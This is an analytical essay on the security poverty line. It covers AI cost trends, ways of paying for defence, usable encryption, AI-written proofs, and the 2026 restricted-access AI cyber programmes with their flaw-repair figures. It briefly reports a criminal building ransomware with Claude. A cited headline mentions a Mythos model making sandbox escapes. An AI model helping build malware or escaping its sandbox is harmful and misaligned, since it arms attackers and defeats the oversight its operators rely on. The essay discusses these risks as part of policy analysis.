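In computer security, buying the product is often a small part of what an adequate defence requires. According to *The Many Faces of the Security Poverty Line* (Farris, 2026), Wendy Nather, then an analyst at 451 Research, coined the phrase "security poverty line" in 2011. The line separates organisations that have the means to defend themselves adequately from those that do not. Nather counts money, expertise, the practical ability to make changes, and influence over suppliers among those means. For example, a large bank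 can tell a software company to repair a flaw or lose the contract, while a dental practice has to accept the software as it is.

Small organisations are more likely to fall below the line because much of the cost of security is fixed. A specialist on £60,000 a year costs £12 per employee at a company of 5,000 and £5,000 per employee at a practice of 12. The practice can share a specialist with others through a service company, but somebody still has to learn how its systems work. Nobody has established what sum marks the line, and it would differ between a bakery and a hospital.

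Baer (2017) argues that individuals' security online depends on their relative wealth. Apple, for example, spends heavily on security and limits which other products work with its own, and its customers pay for both.

The World Economic Forum's annual surveys of executives and security specialists suggest that the gap between small and large organisations has grown. In its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, 35 per cent of small organisations said their resilience to cyberattacks was inadequate, seven times the share in 2022. Among large organisations, the share had nearly halved. In the 2026 edition, 84 per cent of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa were confident that their country could protect critical infrastructure from a major attack, compared with 13 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. The surveys record opinions rather than attacks, and an organisation may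 rate itself lower simply because it has learned more about the danger.

### Cheaper AI and the costs around it

AI might let more organisations afford defence by making expertise cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75 per cent accuracy fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

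Suppose a hospital spends £10,000 a year on AI that looks for flaws, £60,000 on staff who deal with them, £20,000 on testing repairs before installing them, and £30,000 on replacing old equipment. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the AI bill drops to about £770, but the total falls only from £120,000 to £110,770, or 8 per cent. Even if the AI then became free, the hospital would save only another £770. The other costs may rise, because a cheaper search will probably find more flaws to repair.

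AI can also do some of that other work. It could write a repair and test it on a copy of the system. If it took over half the staff's work and half the testing, the total would fall to about £71,000. But a manager would still have to decide when a ward can do without its computers for an hour, and a scanner whose maker no longer supplies updates would still need replacing. How much small organisations save will therefore depend more on how much of this labour AI replaces than on the price of a question.

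Epoch AI's figure also applies only to a fixed level of ability. An organisation that wants to match attackers who use this year's best models has to keep buying newer ones, and their price may not fall at all. Last year's model, at a thirteenth of the price, can still find the flaws it could find last year, but attackers can buy it too.

### Ways to pay

A subsidy is the most direct remedy when buyers ignore the benefit to others. But it has to continue, and some of the money goes to people who would have bought anyway. If 20 of 100 households would pay the full price, a subsidy of 5 per household spends 100 on those 20 without adding to coverage. A government can offer the subsidy only to those who need it, but then it has to find out who they are. Donors can also withdraw their support, and Make Medicines Affordable notes that cuts in international funding already threaten HIV prevention.

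With tiered prices, a seller charges rich buyers more than poor ones, so the rich pay most of the fixed cost. Suppose a drug costs $900 million to develop and $40 a patient to make. One million rich patients can pay $1,000 each, and ten million poor ones can pay $50. At a single price of $1,000, the company covers its costs but ten million people go without the drug. At a single price of $50, it supplies everybody but earns $110 million above the cost of production, far too little to pay for development. If it charges rich patients $1,000 and poor patients $50, it supplies everybody and earns $1,060 million above the cost of production, enough to pay for development.

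If two million more people could pay $300, selling to them would earn the company another $520 million. It may still refuse, because rich buyers would ask for the same price or it hopes to get more by waiting. Countries in this position can be too rich to qualify for the lowest price but unable to afford the highest. Tiered prices also fail if traders can buy in the cheap market and sell in the expensive one.

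A licence from the patent owner lets competing manufacturers bring the price down towards the cost of production. But the owner chooses which countries it covers, and no licensee has to make an unprofitable part of a regimen, such as lenacapavir's starter tablets. A government can instead issue a compulsory licence, which lets others make a drug without the owner's consent. Activists are pressing for this in Latin America, and Médecins Sans Frontières, in a statement carried by allAfrica's *AIDS 2026* (2026), calls on governments to step in if Gilead will not widen access. The threat of a compulsory licence may lead the owner to offer better terms, but if companies come to expect such licences everywhere, they have less reason to pay for research.

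Advance purchase commitments address a different problem. Manufacturers will not build a factory for customers who may never be able to pay. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. In return, manufacturers agreed to sell the vaccines to poor countries for no more than $3.50 a dose. The vaccines were already well advanced in development, so the scheme is better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can lead to an invention. Its designers also had to set the price and the required quality years ahead.

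Commitments can narrow coverage as well. In 2020 rich countries ordered Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Their money helped to pay for factories, but it also gave them first claim on the doses.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is meant to keep part of the supply out of that queue. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the World Health Organization rapid access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The organization would distribute the whole share by risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. If these manufacturers made a billion vaccine doses in the first few months and met the target, the organization would receive 200 million, at least 100 million of them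 free.

That would be enough to protect health workers and many of the people most likely to die, but far less than an equal share, since nearly half of the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The promise also binds only manufacturers that sign contracts with the World Health Organization, and the United States, where several of the largest are based, withdrew from the negotiations in 2025.

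The rules for these contracts are left to an annex, which also covers how countries share samples of dangerous germs and their genetic data. Countries could not agree on the annex in 2025, so they adopted the main text without it and aimed to finish it by May 2026. The main text does not secure any doses by itself, because the agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex, and takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

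A law can instead require makers to build the protection into every product, as the European Union did with engine immobilisers. Buyers then pay through the price of the product, and nobody can save money by leaving the protection out. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does the same for software and connected devices. From December 2027 manufacturers must design them securely and, in most cases, supply free security updates for at least five years. A dental practice then doesn't have to judge or buy the protection separately. But poorer buyers may keep their old equipment longer if new models cost more, and some will keep using a device after its free updates end. The law also excludes medical devices such as hospital scanners, which come under separate EU rules.

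## Can non-experts use the defence correctly?

A subsidy or a law can put a protection in every home, but the protection helps only people who use it correctly. For a bed net, that mostly means hanging it up. Encrypting an email is much harder, as Whitten and Tygar found when they watched educated adults try (*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, 1999).

### Twelve people and a secret itinerary

The program they tested, PGP 5.0, scrambles an email so that only the intended recipient can read it. Each user has a public key and a private key. The public key works like an open padlock that its owner hands out. Anyone can lock a message with it, but only the owner's private key opens it. To write to a colleague, you need the colleague's public key. If you use your own, only you can read the message.

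Whitten and Tygar recruited twelve experienced email users, including some programmers and a medical student. None could explain how public and private keys differ. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt the candidate's secret itinerary and send it to five colleagues. They had to make a pair of keys, publish their own public key, fetch their colleagues' public keys and use those to encrypt the message. They had the manual. A researcher posing as the colleagues also answered questions by email and told them when a message was unreadable.

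Only four of the twelve participants succeeded. Seven used only their own public keys at first, and two of them corrected the mistake. One person made new keys on behalf of all five colleagues, and another never worked out how to encrypt anything. Three sent the itinerary unencrypted, and one of them believed the program had encrypted it automatically.

The buttons were clear to people who already understood the two keys but misled everyone else. A message encrypted with the wrong key also looks normal to its sender, so people got no warning of the mistake. Price played no part in these failures. Wheeler (1999), in *PGP User Interface work at CMU*, called PGP 5.0 a commercial product, but the participants didn't have to buy it. Nobody broke the encryption either.

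Whitten and Tygar call security software usable if the people expected to use it know what they need to do, can work out how to do it, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. People can learn ordinary software by trial and error, but if they leak a secret even once while learning security software, an attacker may already have it. In their study, three participants exposed the itinerary while exploring the program.

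With twelve participants, the results are compatible with a true success rate of about 10 to 65 per cent. But later tests also went badly. In 2006, Sheng and colleagues found that people still struggled with keys in PGP 9 and often could not tell whether it had encrypted a message. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (2015), Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues asked ten pairs of students to exchange encrypted email with Mailvelope, a free browser add-on. One pair succeeded, the only one with a member who had already learned about public-key cryptography.

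### Teach the user or remove the task

Suppose encrypting an email takes five steps and a beginner has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right. Then 33 per cent of beginners complete all five, much as people drop out at each stage of Tanahashi's chain. Both correspondents need to succeed, which happens in 11 per cent of pairs. Training that raises the chance to 90 per cent per step increases the share of successful pairs to 35 per cent. If a designer instead automates three of the steps, 41 per cent of pairs succeed without training.

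Ruoti and colleagues recommend tutorials inside the program and a simple explanation of the keys, although they also want the program to invite new recipients automatically. Employers can require staff to attend training, and some programmes that supplied AI cyber tools in 2026 offered it. But nobody can make home users take a course, and many would see no reason to. Renaud, Volkamer and Renkema-Padmos, in *Why Doesn’t Jane Protect Her Privacy?*, argue that people also neglect encryption because they don't fully understand the threats and have little incentive to act. Automation also protects people who have never thought about the danger, because it doesn't rely on them opening a tutorial.

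The same encryption can be hard to use in one program and easy in another. In *Secure Email* (2021), participants found PGP encryption laborious to use in the email program Thunderbird, but a tool called FlowCrypt solved nearly all the problems they had there.

Whitten and Tygar recognised that automation has a limit. A program can encrypt every message, because hardly anyone wants strangers to read their mail, but users have to decide for themselves which files to share with their accountant.

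### WhatsApp's billion users

In April 2016 WhatsApp, a messaging service with more than a billion users, finished switching on end-to-end encryption, which means that only the devices of the people in a conversation can read the messages. The app makes the keys when someone installs it, WhatsApp's servers pass the public keys to that person's contacts, and the app encrypts each message. Users therefore don't have to do any of the steps that Whitten and Tygar's participants failed at.

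A default also solves the problem that encryption works only if both people in an exchange can use it. If one person in ten can encrypt email and people write to each other at random, only one exchange in a hundred can be encrypted. WhatsApp's change covered both ends of nearly every conversation as people updated the app. Owocki's remark that one person gains little from using encryption applies here, though two people who both use it gain a great deal even if nobody else does.

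When WhatsApp began encrypting messages by default, the main change for users was that they no longer had to do anything to be protected. WhatsApp had dropped its small annual fee a few months earlier, and its app remained closed-source, although the encryption method was public. Encryption clearly reached more people, but the harm it prevented is hard to measure because failed eavesdropping leaves no record.

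### Free and automatic certificates

When you visit your bank's website, a certificate lets your browser check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The browser and the website then use a system called HTTPS to encrypt what they exchange. Website owners used to have to do a lot to provide this protection, although visitors have never had to do anything.

Site owners had to get a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a site. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for one in 2015. Installing a certificate meant typing obscure commands and often took more than an hour. About a fifth of certificates lapsed because owners did not renew them in time, and a 2013 study found that only 45 per cent were set up correctly.

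Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. A program on a website owner's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt responds with a test that normally only someone who controls the site can pass, such as placing a particular file on it. If the file appears, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, which the program installs and later renews. Many owners do not run the program themselves because their web hosting companies do it for them.

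The encrypted share of page loads in the Chrome browser rose from 30–45 per cent in 2015 to 72–95 per cent in 2019. ISRG (2025), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, reports a worldwide rise from below 30 to around 80 per cent over about five years, based on Firefox data, with little change since. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) puts the starting share at 39 per cent. On any of these figures, the share at least roughly doubled. By late 2025 Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites, up from 492 million a year earlier, and issued ten million certificates on some days.

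Let's Encrypt cannot have directly caused most of the rise in encrypted page loads. In 2019 its certificates secured less than 4 per cent of new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. The busiest sites mostly used other authorities. Browsers had also begun to mark unencrypted sites as "not secure". Let's Encrypt mattered more for smaller sites. It supplied 5 per cent of the 1,000 most popular sites, but 35 per cent of the encrypted sites among the top million. Most sites that adopted it had not used HTTPS before.

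Let's Encrypt changed price, usability and openness together, so it is also hard to say which made the difference. A low price was probably not enough, since StartCom, another authority, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites from 2011. Aas and colleagues argue that free and automatic certificates depend on each other. A hosting company couldn't easily fetch certificates for all its customers if it had to pay for each one, and a non-profit couldn't give them away if its staff had to handle each request. ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, spent about $3 million in 2018, or roughly two cents for each domain name it was serving in January 2019. Let's Encrypt also published its method, which helped because other people wrote programs that used it.

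### Google switches on a second step

Google changed the default for its two-step verification but kept the service free. Two-step verification is a form of two-factor authentication, often with a tap on the owner's phone as the second proof of identity. Google had offered it free for years, but in 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than a tenth of active accounts used it.

In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification (2SV) for people who had not asked for it. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that by February 2022 the company had enrolled more than 150 million people and required it of another 2 million YouTube creators. The number of compromised accounts among these users fell by half.

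Kim, who was Google's director of account security, does not explain how the company calculated this. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* notes that Google did not disclose how many accounts were compromised. The wording suggests that Google compared the same accounts before and after enrolment, but SC Magazine understood it to mean that Google compared enrolled accounts with those it had not enrolled.

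The figure would be much weaker evidence on the second reading, which compares enrolled accounts with others. According to HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts* (2022), Google enrolled only accounts that were already suitably configured. Their owners may have been more careful than average. If thieves already broke into these accounts half as often as others, the comparison would show a 50 per cent difference even if the second step did nothing. A comparison over time avoids this problem but could reflect a general fall in attacks. The second step very probably helped, since it blocks anyone who has only a stolen password, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

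| | What changed for users | Price | Openness | Evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2016 | The app handles the keys | Already free | App stayed closed | Nearly all conversations covered, harm prevented unknown |
| Let's Encrypt, 2015 | A program gets and renews certificates | From about $178 to zero | Open method and software | Encrypted page loads about doubled, with several causes |
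| Google, 2021 | Second step switched on | Already free | Stayed closed | Compromised accounts halved, by Google's own count |

These cases weaken the access statement, because two closed products protected very many people once their makers changed a default. They support Owocki's concern for non-experts, but in asking whether non-experts can use a defence, he overlooks the better possibility that they don't need to.

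### What a default costs

When a provider takes over a task, users depend on it to do the task well. PGP users are supposed to check that a public key belongs to the person named on it. WhatsApp users rely on the company's servers to supply the right key, unless they compare security codes with their contacts. Most people lose little by this, since many wouldn't check keys carefully themselves. In Whitten and Tygar's test of PGP, eight participants fetched their colleagues' keys, but only three of them worried about whether to trust the keys, and none used the program's trust ratings.

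A single provider's mistake can also affect everyone it serves. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Even so, a single provider can reduce the average number of failures. If 1,000 website owners each manage their own certificate and each has a 10 per cent chance of a serious error in any year, about 100 sites fail each year. If one provider does the work and has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that affects all 1,000 sites, the average falls to 10 a year. But when that failure happens, all the sites fail on the same day and their owners compete for the same help. The provider is still the safer choice unless failing together makes each failure more than ten times as harmful.

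Let's Encrypt issued 54.5 per cent of certificates in the four weeks to 19 June, according to TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026). That overstates its share of websites, because a site that renews every two months is counted six times as often as one that renews once a year. *Let's Encrypt Cuts Default Certificate Validity to 64 Days* (Arghire, 2026) reports that its certificates, which now last 90 days, will last 64 days by default from February 2027 and 45 days in 2028. If sites renew when a third of the period remains, a site owner whose renewal fails now has 30 days to find another supplier, and will have 15 in 2028.

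In December 2026 a weakness in widely used encryption tested this dependence. AI companies had told the American government about discoveries that affect the security of some current encryption. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the National Security Agency's advice to switch immediately to newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster change, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

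Most people need to do very little. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) tells them to keep their software up to date and leave the rest to industry. *Don't Panic!* (Lefkowitz, 2026), a developer's blog post, says that even most IT professionals need not worry much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, maintains Certbot, a program that fetches certificates from Let's Encrypt. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) describes work to prepare Certbot to protect nearly 50 million domains.

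Certbot can therefore spread a repair as widely as the weakness, but it could also spread a bad choice that widely. The agency's advice surprised Schneier because the replacement methods are relatively new.

People with unusual needs can lose out when a default becomes compulsory. Two-step verification, for example, may lock out an account's rightful owner if they share the account with an elderly parent or often lose their phone. They can avoid this if they are allowed to switch the default off. Google told Fortune (2021) that it expected to require two-step verification for all its users eventually.

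People can also misunderstand what a protection does when it works unseen. *Improving Mental Models Of End To End Encrypted Communications* (Akgul, 2020) reports that some people think encryption protects them from anything, while others think anyone who works in IT can easily break it. WhatsApp's encryption hides what people write, but the company can still see who is writing to whom. Similarly, a certificate shows that a connection is private, not that the website is honest. By some measures, more than half of the fake sites that steal passwords were using HTTPS by 2019, many with free certificates from Let's Encrypt. A visitor who has learned to look for the padlock may trust such a site more than an unencrypted one.

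### An AI in place of the expert

Defaults still need experts, but only at the provider, and AI might reduce the need for them there too. Formal verification is a demanding test of this because it is one of the most specialised jobs in computer security. It involves proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified on all inputs, rather than testing it on some of them. It took around 20 person-years to prove that the core of the seL4 operating system, about 9,000 lines of code, matched its specification. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that for CompCert, a verified program that translates code for computers to run, the proofs are eight times as long as the program. Even with tools that automate much of the work, people often have to add hints that require a knowledge of logic most developers lack.

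In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. For some of them, it first fixed bugs it had found. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the saving, because the seL4 proof covers everything the core is supposed to do, and proving that a program never makes a memory error is a much narrower task. A calculator that answers every sum with zero could still be proved free of memory errors. But the narrower proof is still useful, because attackers commonly use memory errors to take over computers, and few of these libraries would ever have received 20 years of expert attention.

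An AI is well suited to writing proofs because nobody has to trust it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. Maintainers can rely on a proof that passes this check even if they could not have written it themselves.

The maintainer still has to know what the proof shows. Suppose a program sorts patients by urgency, and its specification requires only that the output be in the right order. A program that deleted every patient from the list would meet that specification, because an empty list is never out of order, so it could have a valid proof and still be useless. Someone who understands both the hospital and the logic has to notice that the specification should also require every patient to stay on the list.

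Specialists disagree about how much expertise AI has replaced. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by a specialist at the verification firm Galois, describes an earlier Claude model that could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to manage it. In a later article, *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois argues that AI makes verification much easier for non-experts. Galois sells verification and does not base this claim on a trial. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual work in an earlier project, but people still defined what the AI had to prove.

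Ordinary users could benefit from these proofs without knowing they exist. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends using AI tools to verify small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan to get the verified code adopted. A dental practice might then receive a safer library in a routine update.

The results are less encouraging when untrained people use AI to build things themselves. Lovable uses AI to turn a plain-English description into a working web application. In spring 2025 an employee of a rival company, Replit, scanned 1,645 applications made with Lovable and found that 170, about one in ten, let outsiders read data such as names and email addresses. These applications worked, but their rules on who could see the data were missing or wrong. Deciding who can see data is the kind of choice that Whitten and Tygar thought automation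 could not make.

Experiments with programmers give mixed results. In a Stanford study published in 2023, Neil Perry and colleagues gave some of 47 participants an AI assistant. Those who had it wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues found little difference in a similar experiment with 58 students. Both studies used assistants far weaker than current models, so neither is strong evidence about the quality of code that AI writes now. False confidence may persist as models improve, since someone who can't judge the code has only the assistant's fluent explanation to go by.

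Untrained attackers have an advantage over untrained defenders because they can see whether an attack works. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal who apparently could not have written ransomware unaided had built some with Claude and was selling it for up to $1,200. If the program fails to lock a victim's files, the criminal can ask the AI to try again. A dentist who asks an AI to secure the practice's records sees the same screen whether or not the AI has succeeded. The dentist knows who should be allowed to read the records, but needs an independent check to confirm that nobody else can.

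## Who was given AI tools for cyber defence in 2026, and what followed

An AI model that can help a dentist find a security flaw exposing patient records can also help a thief find it, so its developer has to decide who may use it. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers may exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. But if only a few defenders get it, the rest stay exposed, and attackers may obtain a similar model elsewhere.

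Suppose a defender with the model needs 30 days to find and repair a flaw, and an attacker needs five to find and exploit it. If both get the model on the same day, the defender is exposed for 25 days. If some defenders get it 60 days before everyone else, they finish in time. The other defenders start on the same day as the attackers and are exposed for 25 days, unless the maker of their software had early access and has already repaired the flaw. If a rival company releases a similar model to everyone 20 days after the early users get theirs, even the early users are exposed for five days.

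### Rules for a restricted release

*Asymmetry by Design*, written a year before these tools arrived, calls the strategy of favouring defenders "differential access" and describes three versions. A developer that promotes access opens the model to everybody, or uses subsidies and training to get particular defenders to adopt it. A developer that manages access sorts users into tiers and removes more safeguards for those it trusts more. A developer that denies access by default gives the model to a few vetted defenders and monitors them constantly. The last version is meant for models that would give a small criminal gang the abilities of a state's hackers.

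The choice depends mainly on what the model can do. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests grading each of its skills from 0 to 6, where 2 is the level of an apprentice, 4 an expert and 6 a well-resourced state. The developer should then go by the highest grade, so a model that scores 2 at one skill and 5 at another counts as a 5.

The developer then ranks possible recipients by their criticality, meaning how much other people depend on them, and their maturity, meaning how well they protect themselves and can use AI. "Keystone defenders" such as Apple and Microsoft score high on both and come first, together with critical organisations with low maturity, such as many energy and water companies. Next come "force multipliers" such as independent security researchers. Few people depend on them directly, but they can find flaws in software that millions use. A dental practice scores low on both and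 comes last.

Every recipient should also meet basic standards, including moderately good security, a way to monitor how staff use the model, and a record of resolving past incidents. A small water company could fail to meet these standards even though a whole town depends on it, so *Asymmetry by Design* recommends extra support for such organisations. To help organisations without access, a developer can favour recipients whose work protects others. The owner of a very dangerous model can instead keep it in-house and use it to test other organisations' defences.

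### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started close to denial by default when it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model was good at finding flaws because it could understand and change complex software in general. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

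In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group increased coverage of the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware industries, and that many of its members supply software to others. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which would be true of few regional hospitals.

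Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and people who maintain open-source software would probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of these. But the company was unwilling to release the model generally until it had safeguards that could prevent misuse without obstructing defenders.

Ten days after the expansion, the American export order cut off all customers from the newer Mythos 5 for two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that from August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code without getting access to the model itself. They receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair that a person has to approve. They pay the normal price for the computing and cannot ask the model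 to write an attack. This service resembles the in-house testing in *Asymmetry by Design*. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws is still useful to someone who submits another organisation's code.

In October Anthropic offered help to defenders it had largely missed. Sina Finance's *Anthropic推出范围更广的网络安全防御计划* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that on 6 October Anthropic let people who defend networks use Claude models without the usual blocks on hacking requests. Two days later it launched a free scanning service for open-source projects and a programme that sends models and engineers to organisations running power grids, water systems and transport networks (Anthropic, 2026). Constantin's *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (2026) quotes a warning that this infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

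### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began with a wider group. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which started in February 2026, let individuals apply by proving their identity, partly through an automated check. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The company wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

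OpenAI nevertheless kept its most permissive models for a smaller group. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard model, which refuses many requests that an attacker might make. Approved defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, so they can review code, analyse malware and check that a patch works. A third group, which must pass stricter checks, gets a special model for simulating attacks on systems the group has permission to test.

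By June the programme was part of a larger one, Daybreak, which OpenAI extended that month. According to *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI had agreed access partnerships over the previous month with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions of the European Union. Security companies could also build the models into their own products without giving others direct access. OpenAI expanded this arrangement in August, according to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

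The upper two levels became Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that both are open to approved individuals and organisations, who must verify their identity, accept monitoring and sign a legal statement about how they will use the models. From September individual users also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The newest model for Red users complied with 95 per cent of OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as ones to break into a system by combining several flaws. The model for Blue users complied with 2 per cent, hardly more than the public version. An ordinary approved defender therefore gets help with everyday security work but little with the most dangerous tasks.

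In September OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and technical support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), and hoped defenders would use it within six months. The support is for organisations with few resources, including water companies, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. American organisations come first, and OpenAI intended to include partner countries within weeks. It also began a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American body that shares security information among thousands of public organisations. The pilot gives an initial group guided training and help deciding which flaws to repair first.

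Most of the billion dollars appears to be use of OpenAI's own product, at a price that OpenAI sets. If 20,000 organisations shared it equally, each would get $50,000 worth. An organisation without staff to act on the findings could not spend this on hiring them. If these organisations could not afford the tools themselves, the subsidy would have to continue after six months.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access, later Daybreak |
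|---|---|---|
| Reach | About 50 organisations in April, about 200 in June | Thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September |
| Main test | How many people an attack could harm, and the partner's own security | Identity, secure accounts and permission to do the work |
| Countries | More than 15 in the June group | Partnerships with at least six countries and the EU; subsidy starts in the US |
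| Financial help | $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations, later $35 million in credits for open source | $1 billion in subsidised access and support |
| Who is likely to miss out | Organisations on which few others depend | People who cannot or will not prove their identity, and organisations without staff to use the tools |

The numbers in the first row are not directly comparable, because a single Glasswing partner may have thousands of programmers, while a Daybreak workspace may belong to one small team. Neither number shows how many of the recipients are small.

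By November, similar abilities were also spreading outside the two programmes. The public could use Anthropic's Fable 5, which had filters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had comparable safeguards. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic had released a version of Mythos that was better at finding flaws. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, attackers could by November download a model roughly as good as the one Glasswing's first partners received in April. Those partners would have had a head start of about half a year, and organisations that joined later would have had less.

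### What the tools found, and how much of it anyone repaired

Anthropic published the first results in May. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 400 of them, along with 1,600 less serious ones. Most of this evidence comes from the partners' own counts. They had good reason to keep the details secret until users had installed the repairs, but the secrecy meant outsiders could not check the total.

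Anthropic itself scanned open-source software with Mythos Preview, which by 22 May had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 91 per cent as real flaws but only 62 per cent as high or critical, so the model's severity ratings were often too high. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75.

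Those two figures exclude minor flaws, but Anthropic's later totals include them. For a fair comparison with November, the May starting point is the broader count that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list at the time, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updates every few weeks.

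| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Repairs therefore rose more than sixfold in about five months, and maintainers repaired a larger share of the flaws reported to them. But the number of reported flaws without a known repair also rose, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these are not real flaws, since 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check.

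Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, judges the record much more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them since early September. It uses Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one, while the figure of 629 comes from the dashboard above the ledger. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had already noted a mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 repairs and the ledger showed 202. By the dashboard's figures, maintainers made about 208 repairs over the same two months, rather than 15. The ledger hides most details of a flaw until the period for private repair has ended, which may explain part of the difference.

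The success rate is better measured by dividing repairs by the number of reports sent to maintainers than by all 37,966 findings. Most of the findings were still waiting for someone to check them, and maintainers cannot repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. Some coverage of Garrity's analysis divides by all the findings, which gives a misleading rate of about half a per cent.

The ledger marks 1,670 findings as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as second records of flaws that Anthropic had already found. Garrity also cites these duplicates to suggest that other people find and repair flaws while Anthropic's findings sit in a queue. That surely happens sometimes, but the duplicates are better evidence of careless counting. In November Anthropic removed many of them from its total of reported flaws, leaving the total lower than in October.

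Anthropic claims that 94 per cent of the findings checked by outside firms are real, but according to the same page, this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to repair because attackers can hardly reach them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program cURL, confirmed a much smaller share. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic and looked at 34. He decided that 19 were not security flaws and six were real but of low severity, and he had yet to decide on the other nine. cURL is only one project, and because it has been heavily examined, it probably has fewer serious flaws left than most.

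### Why repair fell behind

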